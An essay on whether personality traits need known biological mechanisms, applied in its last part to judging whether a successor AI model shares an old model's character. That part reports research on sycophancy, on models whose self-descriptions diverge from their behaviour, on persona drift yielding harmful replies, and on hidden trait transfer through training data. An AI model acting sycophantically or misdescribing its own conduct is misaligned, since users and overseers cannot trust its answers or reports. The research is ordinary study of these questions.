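Genes active in the prefrontal cortex were enriched for associations with every trait except agreeableness. Schwaba and colleagues note that this agrees with theories that emphasise the prefrontal cortex in personality development. Agreeableness may be an exception only because the study found far fewer variants for it, which makes any enrichment harder to detect.

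This result is not very specific. The prefrontal cortex is a large part of the brain that contributes to planning, emotion, social judgement and much else. DeYoung and colleagues had predicted that part of it would matter for conscientiousness, but the genetic result was similar for traits as different as neuroticism and openness, so it cannot explain why one person is anxious and another is curious. The variants for all five traits were also concentrated in genes that are active in neurons and rarely tolerate serious damage, a pattern geneticists also find for psychiatric disorders and cognitive ability.

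Some genetic effects on a trait may arise through something psychologists wouldn't call its basis. *Personality Genomics*, a review by Schwaba and colleagues, mentions the hypothesis that nearly every variant in the genome will eventually be found to be associated with personality. Many variants might be associated only indirectly, because they affect something else that is correlated with the trait. If that is right, finding more genes may not lead researchers to a small set of mechanisms.

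### A basis, a correlate and a mechanism

Three claims about extraversion need different evidence: that it has a basis in the brain, that it correlates with a brain measure, and that we know how the brain produces it. Writers on personality often move from the first to the second and on to the third.

There is very good evidence that traits have some basis in the brain. Injuries and drugs can change personality, and the genetic variants associated with traits are concentrated near genes active in neurons. The null results from brain scans do not contradict this, because a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of nerve cells, and two people's cells could be connected quite differently in regions of the same size.

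Almost any lasting difference between people has a basis in the brain, including learned ones. People who speak Hindi differ somewhere in the brain from people who don't, yet McCrae and Costa count this ability as a characteristic adaptation rather than a trait. So a basis in the brain does not show that a trait is inborn or that it has a single inner cause.

The evidence for brain correlates of traits is much weaker. No link between the size of a brain region and any of the Big Five has replicated well across large studies. Patterns of connectivity may modestly predict some traits, but the results depend on the method and on what the researchers adjust for.

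Even a brain feature that reliably correlates with a trait may not cause it. In the Scottish study, the link between conscientiousness and a thicker cortex weakened once the researchers allowed for smoking and physical signs of long-term stress. Conscientious people may have a thicker cortex partly because they are less likely to smoke. In that case the trait would have affected the thickness of the cortex, which could not explain the conscientious behaviour that came before it.

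To know the mechanism behind a trait, researchers would have to identify its parts, describe what each does and show that changing one changes the trait. For extraversion, they might measure people's sensitivity to reward in several tasks, alter it with a drug and ask friends who did not know about the drug whether these people had become more outgoing over the following weeks. They would also have to show that natural differences in the same system account for ordinary differences between people, because a drug can change behaviour without acting on whatever normally makes people differ, just as aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin does not cause them.

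Nobody has established a mechanism of this kind for any of the Big Five. DeYoung's account of extraversion comes closest, since it specifies a process, a neurotransmitter and some brain regions, and drug experiments give it some support. The broader idea that traits reflect the settings of a control system could still be true even if he is wrong about dopamine and serotonin, because other chemicals or circuits could provide those settings. McCrae and Costa's claim that traits have biological bases is more general and so harder to refute. The brain evidence is consistent with it, but equally consistent with a theory in which experience shapes those bases throughout life.

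## Whether trait realism depends on mechanisms

Trait realists maintain that traits help to cause behaviour, although nobody yet knows the mechanisms. One can argue that their view relies on mechanisms all the same:

1. Trait realists hold that traits cause behaviour.
2. A pattern of behaviour cannot cause itself.
3. So a trait must be something other than the pattern.
4. Realists say that this other thing is biological.
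5. So trait realism relies on biological mechanisms.

The conclusion is vague because a view can rely on something in several ways. Steps 2 and 4 also need qualifying. Step 2 comes from an old objection to trait psychology, and supporters of that objection usually conclude that traits explain nothing.

### The circularity objection

Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, starts with the claim that one factory makes more goods than another because it is more productive. Being more productive just means making more goods, so the claim repeats what it was meant to explain. "He goes to parties because he is sociable" has the same fault if "sociable" only means that he does things like going to parties. Boag calls this fault "verbal magic", a term from the psychologist John Maze, and repeats B. F. Skinner's warning that people who think they have found a cause will stop looking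 for one.

Boag's main principle, taken from David Hume, is that a cause must precede its effect and be distinct from it. Boag takes this to mean that a cause must have properties of its own, which someone could in principle describe without mentioning the effect. A chemist can describe the molecular structure of glass without mentioning that glass breaks, but nobody can describe fragility that way, because "fragile" means that the glass would break if struck. Boag concludes that fragility is a relation between the glass and certain situations, not a property inside the glass.

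Reification is the mistake of treating a relation as a thing or an inner property. A difference between two people, for example, is not inside either of them. Boag thinks psychologists make this mistake about tendencies, much as medieval scholars did when they attributed the heartbeat to a "pulsific faculty". Their only evidence for the faculty was the heartbeat itself, and the name concealed that they did not know the cause.

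In 1995 McCrae and Costa defined traits as differences in "tendencies" to show consistent patterns of thought, feeling and action. They also called a trait a property of the individual that explains such patterns. Boag replies that a tendency is always a tendency to do something, so it can't be the independent property that the explanation needs. McCrae and Costa also say that a trait is not a pattern of motives, wishes or attitudes, and they do not equate it with any biological structure. Boag thinks this leaves nothing for a trait to be, and that evidence could no more count against a trait than against a soul.

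Step 4 is therefore slightly inaccurate about McCrae and Costa, who say that traits are based on biology, not that they are biological structures. They give two reasons. First, several biological processes might support the same trait, and these might differ between people, so even Martians with a different kind of nervous system could in principle have human traits. Second, no scan or dissection would find a tendency to seek novelty among the brain's neurons. Boag accepts the point about dissection but thinks it undermines their position, since it implies that the tendency is not an inner property that could cause anything.

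*Evolutionary and differential psychology* makes a similar complaint that researchers calculate broad traits from the same behaviours the traits are supposed to explain.

Boag says people must have inner characteristics that make their behaviour consistent. Eysenck's theory meets his test, because a physiologist can describe the brain's arousal system without mentioning the behaviour it is meant to explain, such as going to parties. But in that theory extraversion is still only the pattern of behaviour that the arousal system causes. In *Personality dynamics, motivation, and the logic of explanation*, Boag (2018) finds that newer "dynamic" theories avoid many of the problems of latent traits but still lack a satisfactory account of motivation.

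The objection rules out explaining a man's party-going by his habit of going to parties. But a pattern of behaviour can cause other things, as when a sociable man catches COVID at a party, and one part of the pattern can affect another, as in the network account. Step 3 follows only if the trait has to explain the whole pattern, which is what McCrae and Costa want it to do.

A word that describes something by its effects can also refer to the cause of those effects. A detective who speaks of "the murderer" identifies someone only by what that person did. "The murderer killed the victim" is uninformative but true, and the police may yet discover the murderer's name and height. A realist could similarly use "extraversion" for whatever it is in people that makes them outgoing. McCrae and Costa make this harder for themselves by saying that nobody could find the tendency in a brain, which is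 a little like saying that the murderer is not an actual person.

### Surplus meaning

McCrae and Costa conceded in 1995 that explaining aggressive acts by a trait of aggressiveness might be circular if the explanation went no further. They argued that such an explanation becomes useful when it carries "surplus meaning", which allows people to infer things beyond the observations they started with. In their 2008 chapter, they point out that a measure of sociability predicts how cheerful a woman will be a year later and how sociable her identical twin is. In *The Five Factor Theory of Personality*, Costa and McCrae (2019) write that if people describe themselves as cheerful and high-spirited, a psychologist can infer that they are extraverted and guess, with better than chance accuracy, that sales or management jobs would interest them.

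Boag accepts these predictions but denies that they answer the objection. If behaviours A, B and C usually occur with D, one can predict D without knowing what produces any of them. He thinks the surplus must be information about what the trait is, apart from what it does.

Prediction alone does not identify a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not produce it. The barometer is reliable because both it and the storm depend on air pressure. The prediction about twins supports a similar inference. A summary of one woman's acts includes nothing about her twin sister. If it predicts how the sister behaves, even when the two grew up apart, they probably share something that affects them both.

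The prediction's success is good evidence for a cause but does little to identify it, because the prediction would succeed whether or not a single trait linked the twins' shared genes to their behaviour.

Scientists have often been right to believe in causes they could not yet describe physically. In the 1860s Gregor Mendel inferred from his experiments with peas that plants carry hereditary factors, without knowing what the factors were made of. But he could describe more than their effects on the peas. He proposed that each plant has two factors for a given characteristic and passes on one, which let him calculate that about three-quarters of the offspring of hybrid plants would have round peas. McCrae and Costa also describe more than the effects of basic tendencies on behaviour. They claim that the tendencies come from biology and that ordinary experience does not change them. These claims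 are testable to some extent, but they are much less specific than Mendel's, and the claim about experience may well be false.

### How a disposition is related to its basis

If traits are dispositions, as McCrae and Costa say, they can cause something only if dispositions can. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and philosophers have asked whether its fragility causes anything that its physical structure doesn't.

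Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argue in *Three theses about dispositions* that every disposition has a causal basis, that this basis is distinct from the disposition, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. Their claims also cover dispositions that only make a response probable, which is important for personality because even a very sociable person turns down some invitations.

Their case for distinctness starts from the fact that different structures can make things fragile. If one object is fragile because of how its molecules bond and another because of irregularities in a crystal, fragility cannot be identical to both structures, because the structures are not identical to each other. But then the disposition seems not to be a further cause of the glass breaking, since the blow and the molecular bonding are together enough to break it.

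On this view, extraversion is real and has a basis, but the basis, rather than extraversion itself, causes a man to go to a party. A listener told that "he went because he is extraverted" would still learn that something about the man, and not only the occasion, explains why he went.

The argument that dispositions do nothing may also imply that molecular bonding does nothing, since the behaviour of electrons is enough to break the glass. Yet nobody concludes that bonding has no effect. Prior and her colleagues could answer that the bonding is nothing over and above the electrons, but someone might then say that fragility is nothing over and above the bonding.

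That is more or less David Armstrong's position. If fragility is whatever makes a glass break when struck, and the bonding makes it break, then fragility is the bonding. Similarly, John's extraversion would be some state of his brain. This meets Boag's demand, because the brain state has properties of its own even though the word "extraversion" identifies it by its effects.

Different structures can support the same disposition, which is a difficulty for Armstrong. In *Dispositions and Token Identity*, Paterson (2021) says that anyone who identifies dispositions with their bases must account for this. On the orthodox view, as Paterson describes it, the problem concerns only kinds, not particular cases. A particular glass's fragility can still be its bonding, and a particular crystal's fragility can be its irregular structure. Likewise, John's extraversion could be one brain state and Jane's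 another. Each would cause behaviour, but "extraversion" would not name a single kind of cause.

*Representing dispositions* adopts a third approach, which it attributes to Stephen Mumford, Brian Ellis and George Molnar. They regard dispositions as properties in their own right that are causally relevant to what happens. One attraction of this view is that a disposition can be a more useful explanation than a molecular description. If assorted ornaments break in the post, "they were fragile" explains all the breakages at once, while describing each ornament's molecules would make it harder to see what they had in common.

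Some philosophers who take this approach believe in "bare" dispositions, which have no further basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats their existence as an open question. An electron's tendency to repel other electrons is a plausible candidate, because electrons have no known parts that could explain it. Extraversion is a poor candidate, because brains have many parts, and damage to them can change someone's personality. So even a philosopher who accepts bare dispositions in physics has little reason to expect them in psychology.

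### Explaining by reasons

In *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits*, an unpublished conference paper, Nilsson (2015) argues that psychologists have accepted a false choice by assuming that a trait can explain behaviour only if it reduces to something material. Some therefore look for the material cause, which Nilsson thinks has proved extraordinarily problematic, while others conclude that traits explain nothing.

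Nilsson proposes that trait explanations give reasons for an act by showing how it fits into a coherent pattern that makes sense of why a rational person would do it. Suppose a woman leaves a secure job to spend a year in Peru. Someone who knows what she values, and that she is very open to experience, can see why the trip seemed worth giving up the job. On Nilsson's account, material causes can explain how she came to have this personality, but not why her decision makes sense in light of it.

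This avoids the circularity because the reason adds information that was not in the description of the act, but it still involves causes. Suppose a man likes being around people and also wants to please his employer. Either reason would make his decision to go to the office party look sensible, even if he did not act on it. If he went only to be around people, it is hard to say what makes this true except that his liking for people caused him to go and his wish to please his employer did not.

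Some effects of traits also have little to do with rational choice. An anxious man may lie awake worrying about a lift he knows to be safe. Costa and McCrae point out that failing to keep to a diet can express someone's personality as much as keeping to it. Reasons may explain much of what an open or agreeable person does, but neuroticism often interferes with people doing what they have reason to do.

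### Whole trait theory

William Fleeson, who studied how people act from moment to moment, developed a different answer to the circularity objection with Eranda Jayawickreme. In their account, called whole trait theory, every trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's momentary states. For example, if a woman rated how extraverted she was being from 1 to 7 at fifty moments over two weeks, her ratings might range from 2 to 7 and average 4.8. The explanatory part is the psychological processes that produce this distribution, such as how she interprets situations and what she is trying to achieve in them.

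Fleeson and Jayawickreme count both parts as one trait because the processes cause the states. They can therefore say that extraversion explains talkative behaviour without saying that the behaviour explains itself. Researchers can also study the explanatory part independently. For example, they can ask people before an event whether they want to make friends there and then watch how they behave, or encourage half of them to adopt that goal and see whether that half talks more.

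The theory shows that step 4 is not true of all realists, because the theory's mechanisms are psychological. Presumably the brain carries them out, but a researcher can study goals and interpretations without knowing how. The theory depends on mechanisms more openly than Five-Factor Theory does, because it treats these processes as half of the trait. McCrae and Costa would object that goals are characteristic adaptations, and that the theory describes how a trait is expressed but leaves out the trait itself.

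### Whether the meaning, the trait or the evidence depends on a mechanism

Step 5 could mean that a mechanism is part of what trait words mean. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that a statement about a disposition only predicts what would happen in certain circumstances. Petersson (1999) disagrees, arguing that to call something fragile is to claim some knowledge of its inner nature.

A case from the philosopher C. B. Martin counts against Ryle. A dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live when a conductor touches it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, yet the wire is not live now. As *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* explains, David Lewis responded by building a causal basis into the definition of a disposition. On his definition, a thing is disposed to respond in some way if it has an intrinsic property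 that would help cause the response, provided the thing kept that property long enough. The dead wire has no such property, since it would conduct only by becoming a different sort of wire.

The same problem could arise with people. Suppose a timid man has a friend who always gives him a strong drink before he meets anyone. He would chat happily at any party, but most people would not call him outgoing, because the drink changes him first.

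Ordinary trait words also seem to imply that the source of the behaviour is in the person. If doctors discovered that someone else had directed all of a man's generous acts by sending radio signals to his muscles, his friends would stop calling him generous, however reliable the signals were. This does not mean that "generous" refers to neurons, or that people who use the word must know how generosity works. Psychologists can also define traits without reference to inner causes, as Buss and Craik did and as DeYoung does in his main definition.

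A trait realist needs each person's traits to have some basis in that person, whether or not the definition of a trait mentions one. Suppose two women would respond differently to the same invitations for years, whatever their circumstances. Something about the women must account for this. Otherwise the difference would have lasted only by chance, and nobody would have grounds for expecting it to continue.

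Trait realism implies very little about what the basis of a trait is like. The basis might be a few settings of a control system or a large number of learned habits. Even a network of habits and feelings that sustain one another is a mechanism, in the sense of organised parts that produce a pattern. Someone can therefore be a realist about extraversion while denying that it has a single cause.

The evidence for traits does not depend on knowing the mechanism. McCrae and Costa recall that in the 1970s many psychologists believed traits were fictions. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were especially suspect, because a high rating on either might only mean that the rater liked the person. Later studies found that people agreed moderately well with their friends and spouses when rating themselves on all five traits. Accepting that result requires no theory of the brain. *Conceptual and methodological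 issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* maintains that traits exist outside the minds of the people who judge them, but researchers have to infer them from their consequences.

*The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* is more sceptical. It argues that people who call the weather "brisk" should not conclude that the climate contains a disposition of briskness, and that calling someone neurotic may likewise reveal more about the observer than about the person observed. The comparison supports the sceptic less than it first appears to. When two walkers agree that the day is brisk, the word reflects how the weather feels to them, but they usually agree because the temperature is low and the wind is fresh. The sceptic's better point is that "brisk" does not specify these conditions, and an explanation of the weather would have to.

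McCrae and Costa draw on biology when they argue that traits are real. They say that heritability also demonstrates the reality of traits, and they ask why anyone should doubt that "neuropsychic structures" exist when neuroscientists are explaining the biological bases of personality. The brain research does not justify that much confidence. But even if every brain finding turned out to be mistaken, the agreement between raters and the predictions about later behaviour would remain.

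A trait could also exist without the usual evidence for it. McCrae and Costa imagine a utopia whose inhabitants are all clones of one well-adjusted extravert. If traits were completely heritable, everyone would have the same extraversion and any differences in their scores would be measurement error, so correlations could not show that extraversion affected anything. But the clones would still talk loudly and laugh often, and McCrae and Costa think their extraversion would be part of the reason. They use the example against Borsboom and colleagues, who argued that differences between people do not establish what causes one person's behaviour. The example shows that a cause can operate without varying between people, but it does not show that traits are such causes.

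### Some mechanism or the same mechanism

These two claims are easy to confuse:

- For every extravert there is some mechanism that makes that person extraverted.
- There is some mechanism that makes every extravert extraverted.

The arguments so far support only the weaker claim. The stronger claim does not follow from it, just as everyone having a mother does not mean that one person is everyone's mother.

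An exchange about cars illustrates the difference. The psychologist Daniel Cervone pointed out that when a car breaks down, a failed fuel pump explains the breakdown much better than the unreliability of that model does. He argued that "unreliable" does not refer to anything in the car that helped cause the breakdown. McCrae and Costa reply that a good mechanic can see unreliability under the bonnet, in the poor design, shoddy workmanship and flimsy materials. They call unreliability an "elliptical" explanation, one that points to causes without specifying them, and they think traits explain behaviour in the same way.

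Their reply is convincing up to a point. Saying that a car broke down because it is unreliable rules out some explanations, such as that the driver forgot to fill the tank. But one unreliable car may have a weak fuel pump and another bad wiring. A buyer can expect trouble from both, but a mechanic can't tell what to repair just from knowing that they are unreliable. If extraversion is like unreliability, every extravert has something that makes them outgoing, but we may learn little about one extravert's brain by studying another's.

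McCrae and Costa's remark about Martians suggests that they can accept this. But they also describe extraversion as one basic tendency that develops biologically in much the same way in everyone. That description fits better if extraverts share a mechanism. The twin studies give little support to the idea that each trait has a single cause, and brain research has found no mechanism that all extraverts share.

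Some realists may still want traits to be like gold, which chemists define by its atoms. A metal with different atoms is not gold, even if it looks the same. For other realists, jade is a better comparison. Nineteenth-century chemists found that the name covered two different minerals, but people kept calling both jade and did not conclude that jade did not exist. If extraversion turns out to have several unrelated bases, psychologists could likewise keep the word, though not as the name of one inner cause.

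Step 5 is therefore true if it means that realism requires each person's traits to have some basis in that person, but false if it means that realism requires a known mechanism or the same mechanism in everyone. Only a realist who thinks of traits as something like gold has to defend the claim that everyone shares the same mechanism.

### Two people who would always act alike

The philosophical positions come apart most clearly over two people who would behave identically in every situation for different neural reasons. The simple model of invitations can supply such a pair. Suppose that a woman goes out if

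s × r > k × c

where r, s and c are again the promised reward, her sensitivity to it and the effort involved, and k is how heavily effort weighs with her. Let s and k both be 1 for Ellen and both be 2 for Marta. Dividing each side by s gives

r > (k/s) × c

The ratio k/s is 1 for both Ellen and Marta, so each goes out whenever the reward exceeds the effort. No invitation, however tempting or tiring, could make them choose differently from each other, as longer journeys did with Nina and Clara. Suppose also that Ellen and Marta feel the same about their evenings, because otherwise a definition of traits that includes feelings would already tell them apart.

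| Position | What extraversion is | Do Ellen and Marta have the same extraversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Buss and Craik | A summary of past acts | Only if they have acted alike so far |
| DeYoung's main definition | A stable pattern of response | Yes |
| Prior and colleagues | A disposition distinct from its basis | Yes, but different bases cause what they do |
| Armstrong | The basis itself | Each has her own, and the two bases differ |
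| Mumford, Ellis and Molnar | A causally relevant property in its own right | Yes |
| McCrae and Costa | A basic tendency that biology supports | Probably, given what they say about Martians |
| Nilsson | Part of a pattern that makes sense of behaviour | Yes, if they act for the same reasons |
| Whole trait theory | Momentary states and the processes behind them | Their states match, but the processes may not |

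Buss and Craik's answer is the strangest. Suppose Ellen lives in a city and Marta keeps a remote lighthouse, but Marta would do exactly what Ellen does if they changed places. Ellen would have a much longer record of sociable acts, so on Buss and Craik's account she would be more extraverted. This is a good reason to define traits partly by what people would do in other circumstances.

Armstrong's supporters can avoid saying that the women have different traits by using "extraversion" to mean having some state that makes a person outgoing, since both women have one. But the women would then share the disposition, while each woman's own brain state would cause her behaviour, which is close to what Prior and her colleagues say. Whole trait theory's answer depends on how finely one describes the processes. If Ellen and Marta have the same goals and see every situation alike, a psychologist may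 count their processes as the same, but a neuroscientist who measured s and k would not.

The phrase "in every situation" also has to exclude some events. A drug that raised sensitivity to reward by 1 would change Ellen's s to 2 and Marta's to 3, so k/s would fall to 1/2 for Ellen and 2/3 for Marta. If an outing took 6 units of effort, Ellen would then go whenever the reward was above 3, and Marta only when it was above 4. An injury or an illness of old age could make them act differently in the same way. The two women had the same disposition before the drug if taking it counts as a change to the women themselves, but not if it counts as one more situation.

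The better description depends partly on what one wants to know. A friend deciding whether to invite Ellen or Marta to dinner can ignore the difference between them, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug has to take it into account.

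## What the human case implies for judging an AI model's character

Suppose a company wants to replace an AI model with a new one. It records how the old model responds to a huge range of requests and trains the new model until its responses match. The new model seems just as patient, cautious and long-winded as the old one, but the computation inside it is different.

A dispositional criterion counts two systems as having the same character if they would behave alike across the relevant situations. By that rule, the successor has the old model's character. A mechanistic criterion also requires relevantly similar inner machinery, which the successor may lack. One argument for the mechanistic criterion starts from human traits:

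1. Human traits are real only because mechanisms produce the behaviour.
2. The same standard should apply to AI models.
3. So two models that behave alike share a character only if they also share a mechanism.

The third step doesn't follow, because trait realism requires a trait to have some basis in each person, but not the same basis in everyone. If the inner causes of extraversion can differ between two people, the inner causes of patience can differ between two models. The step would follow only if each trait were a single kind of inner cause wherever it occurs, and research on twins and brains gives little support for that.

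Models might still differ from people in ways that favour the mechanistic criterion. The meaning of "behave alike" also matters, because a company can compare two models only on requests it has tried. If they agree on 3,000 randomly chosen requests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about one in a thousand requests of that sort (3 ÷ 3,000). At ten million requests a day, that allows up to about 10,000 disagreements a day. The test provides no such limit for unfamiliar kinds of request. The dispositional criterion may cover those too, so even a perfect test record doesn't prove that the successor meets it.

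### Questionnaires and behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining on a vast amount of text sets the weights so that the resulting "base" model predicts how text continues. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Checking a questionnaire's reliability requires many differing sets of answers, so the team produced 1,250 sets per model by varying the wording of the instructions and adding one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as one from someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. The larger models with post-training gave the most reliable answers, and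 their scores related to other psychological tests much as human scores do. The researchers could also raise or lower a trait by putting adjectives in the prompt, which affected the social media posts a model wrote.

All 1,250 sets of answers came from one network, whereas in a human study they would come from 1,250 people. Consistent answers may therefore show only that the model has learned which human traits go together. A good novelist could fill in the questionnaire consistently for 1,250 characters without sharing any of their personalities. Serapio-García himself says in a news item from St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, that models can reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user.

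*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers to questionnaires predict what it does. Twelve post-trained models, from a small version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy, which here meant changing an answer to agree with the user. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction that human research would predict, when chance would give 50 per cent. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82 per cent. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy hardly changed.

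Perhaps the Big Five are the wrong traits for a language model. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, each answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis gave five reliable factors that did not match the Big Five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

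Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated them, each skipping responses from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human ratings of each model correlated with the AI ratings at .51 on average, but with the models' self-descriptions at only .09. For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-descriptions was −.14. Verbosity was a partial exception at .40. With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise, but a moderate average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings is unlikely.

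*AgentHabit* (2026) found a similar gap when models carried out everyday tasks. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions about 23 of their own habits, such as what they do when they cannot meet all of a user's requirements. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance.

People's ratings of themselves agree moderately well with their friends' ratings, so self-reports are much better evidence about people than about these models. Models may still have traits, because the raters in Contreras's study agreed about which models were more cautious, and a trait in DeYoung's sense is a pattern of that kind. A company that wants a new model to keep the old one's character should therefore compare what the two models do, since the new one could reproduce every questionnaire answer and still behave quite differently.

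### Directions inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a model. As it processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. To find a direction associated with a trait, researchers average the activations when the model shows the trait, and subtract the average when it shows the opposite:

v = mean activation (trait) − mean activation (opposite)

Researchers can then measure how far the activations in a new conversation lie along the vector v, or add a multiple of v to the activations, which is called steering, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

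Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" of this kind in 2025. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) reports that they could use the vectors to monitor and change traits such as sycophancy in models whose weights anyone can download. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to each of the Big Five to measure traits without relying on questionnaire answers. But *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which Big Five directions were better at detecting traits than at changing them, and another in which the five directions were not independent.

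*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped a wider range of characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and collected 1,200 responses per role. In all three models, the activations varied most along a line from fantastical characters to those resembling the usual helpful assistant. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from that end, sometimes with harmful results. When the researchers kept the activations within a normal range, the models gave fewer harmful or bizarre replies.

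Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for the source of the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. They steered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B while the models answered questionnaires or played two gambling games. Steering directions built from descriptions of personality clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed the gambling in none of 40. Directions built from a model's own choices in a game changed the gambling in all 16 tests and had little effect on the answers. Even these did not reflect a general taste for risk, because a direction from one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other. Combining two directions often made a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more.

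In these small models, then, "risk-taking" doesn't refer to a single inner quantity that affects both the model's self-descriptions and its behaviour. Larger models may be different, since Han and colleagues found that the largest Qwen model's answers matched its behaviour better.

Steering tests causes more directly than anything in the research on human brains, because researchers can repeat an exact intervention and compare it with random changes of the same size. But showing that a change along some direction makes a model more cautious does not explain how the network produces caution. Loi also warns that researchers construct these directions from the contrasts they choose, so a persona vector is not a small copy of the model's character.

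The old model's directions would not carry over directly to the successor, because the same position in each model's list of numbers may not mean the same thing. Researchers would have to find the successor's directions separately and compare what the two sets do. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison by ranking the roles along the main line in each model. The roles' positions correlated at more than .92 between every pair of models, which suggests that models with different weights can have a similar internal organisation.

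### What could play the part of biology

Heritability describes differences within a population, so a single model has no heritability. A million copies of it would all have the same weights, so any differences in their behaviour would come from prompts or chance. The share of the differences due to weights would be zero, even though the weights help to produce everything the copies do. The 1,250 sets of answers that Serapio-García and colleagues collected from each model form a population of this kind.

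Researchers could create a more varied population. They might take 20 base models, train each in five ways and calculate how much of the variance in caution is associated with the base model. But the result would depend on which models and training methods they chose, much as human heritability depends on how much people's circumstances vary.

A model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, resembles genes in that it exists before training. But an untrained network with random weights produces gibberish, so architecture alone gives it no character. The trained weights are more like an adult brain, because they help produce the model's behaviour but also contain the results of everything it has learned. McCrae and Costa, by contrast, separate basic tendencies from learned habits.

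The base model is a better candidate for the counterpart to human genes. *Inherited Weights* (2026) defines a "family" as a set of models with the same pretrained ancestor, and lists knowledge, cultural defaults and patterns of opinion among the things they inherit. Lu and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 and found that the main differences between characters were nearly identical in both. Post-training may therefore partly select among characters that the base model can already imitate.

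But the base model's tendencies also come from training, and later training can change them a great deal. Han and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions, and the post-trained versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness and 1 standard deviation lower on neuroticism. These scores are only self-reports, but nothing suggests that models have basic tendencies that training cannot alter.

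A model can also acquire a trait from another model in a way that looks a little like heredity. In "subliminal learning", a teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the student may pick up a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. It is uncertain how general the effect is, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to one training method. The trait passes through training data, so this is closer to learning than to genetic inheritance.

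No part of an AI model plays every role that biology plays in Five-Factor Theory. This matters if traits must be inborn, but trait realism requires only that traits have a basis in whatever has them. A model's learned weights can provide that basis, so its character could come entirely from training and still be real.

Developers can also copy a model's weights exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. The copy would meet any mechanistic criterion for having the same character that depends only on the model itself. But if having the same character required identical weights, even the smallest update would give a model a new character. People's brains change every day, and we don't conclude from this that their characters do too.

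### The case for judging by dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel holds that an extravert is someone disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. On his view, the brain produces these dispositions, but the trait consists of the dispositions themselves. Anything with exactly the same dispositions would therefore be equally extraverted, however different it was inside.

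Schwitzgebel writes mainly about belief, which he thinks works the same way. He imagines an alien that recoils from plaid dungarees, would never wear them except as a joke and thinks less of anyone who does. Most people would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, without asking how its mind works. He says people attribute beliefs because they care how others will act and feel. If there were separate words for believers with human machinery and believers with alien machinery, people would need a third word for what the two groups shared, and they would use that word most.

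The same reasoning applies to the successor. If "patient" meant having the old model's machinery, users would need a new word for the successor's equally patient replies. They would also need a word that covers both models, which "patient" already does. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalism about belief assumes too much about how minds are built.

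He counts conscious experiences among the relevant dispositions, so his view is not purely about behaviour. If the old model had feelings and its successor had none, the two would differ on his account even if they always gave the same replies. To avoid settling whether AI systems are conscious, he proposes the term "belief*" for a state that has the right behavioural dispositions but may lack the experience. One could use "character*" in the same way.

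Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers more cautiously attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models based on their behaviour, leaving open whether these are real beliefs and desires. A successor model that always behaved like its predecessor would have the same quasi-beliefs.

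A successor with the old model's character would not necessarily be the same thing users were talking to before. Chalmers identifies what a user talks to with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, so even two conversations with the old model would involve two such entities. Loi separates sameness of character from sameness of the individual. A guitarist who can improvise a convincing solo in David Gilmour's style shares the style without being Gilmour, and one individual can also lose a familiar character. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) also argues that preserving a system's circuits or dispositions doesn't determine which descendant counts as its continuation. The objection that the successor is "not really the old model" may therefore be correct, but it doesn't count against the dispositional criterion, which concerns only character.

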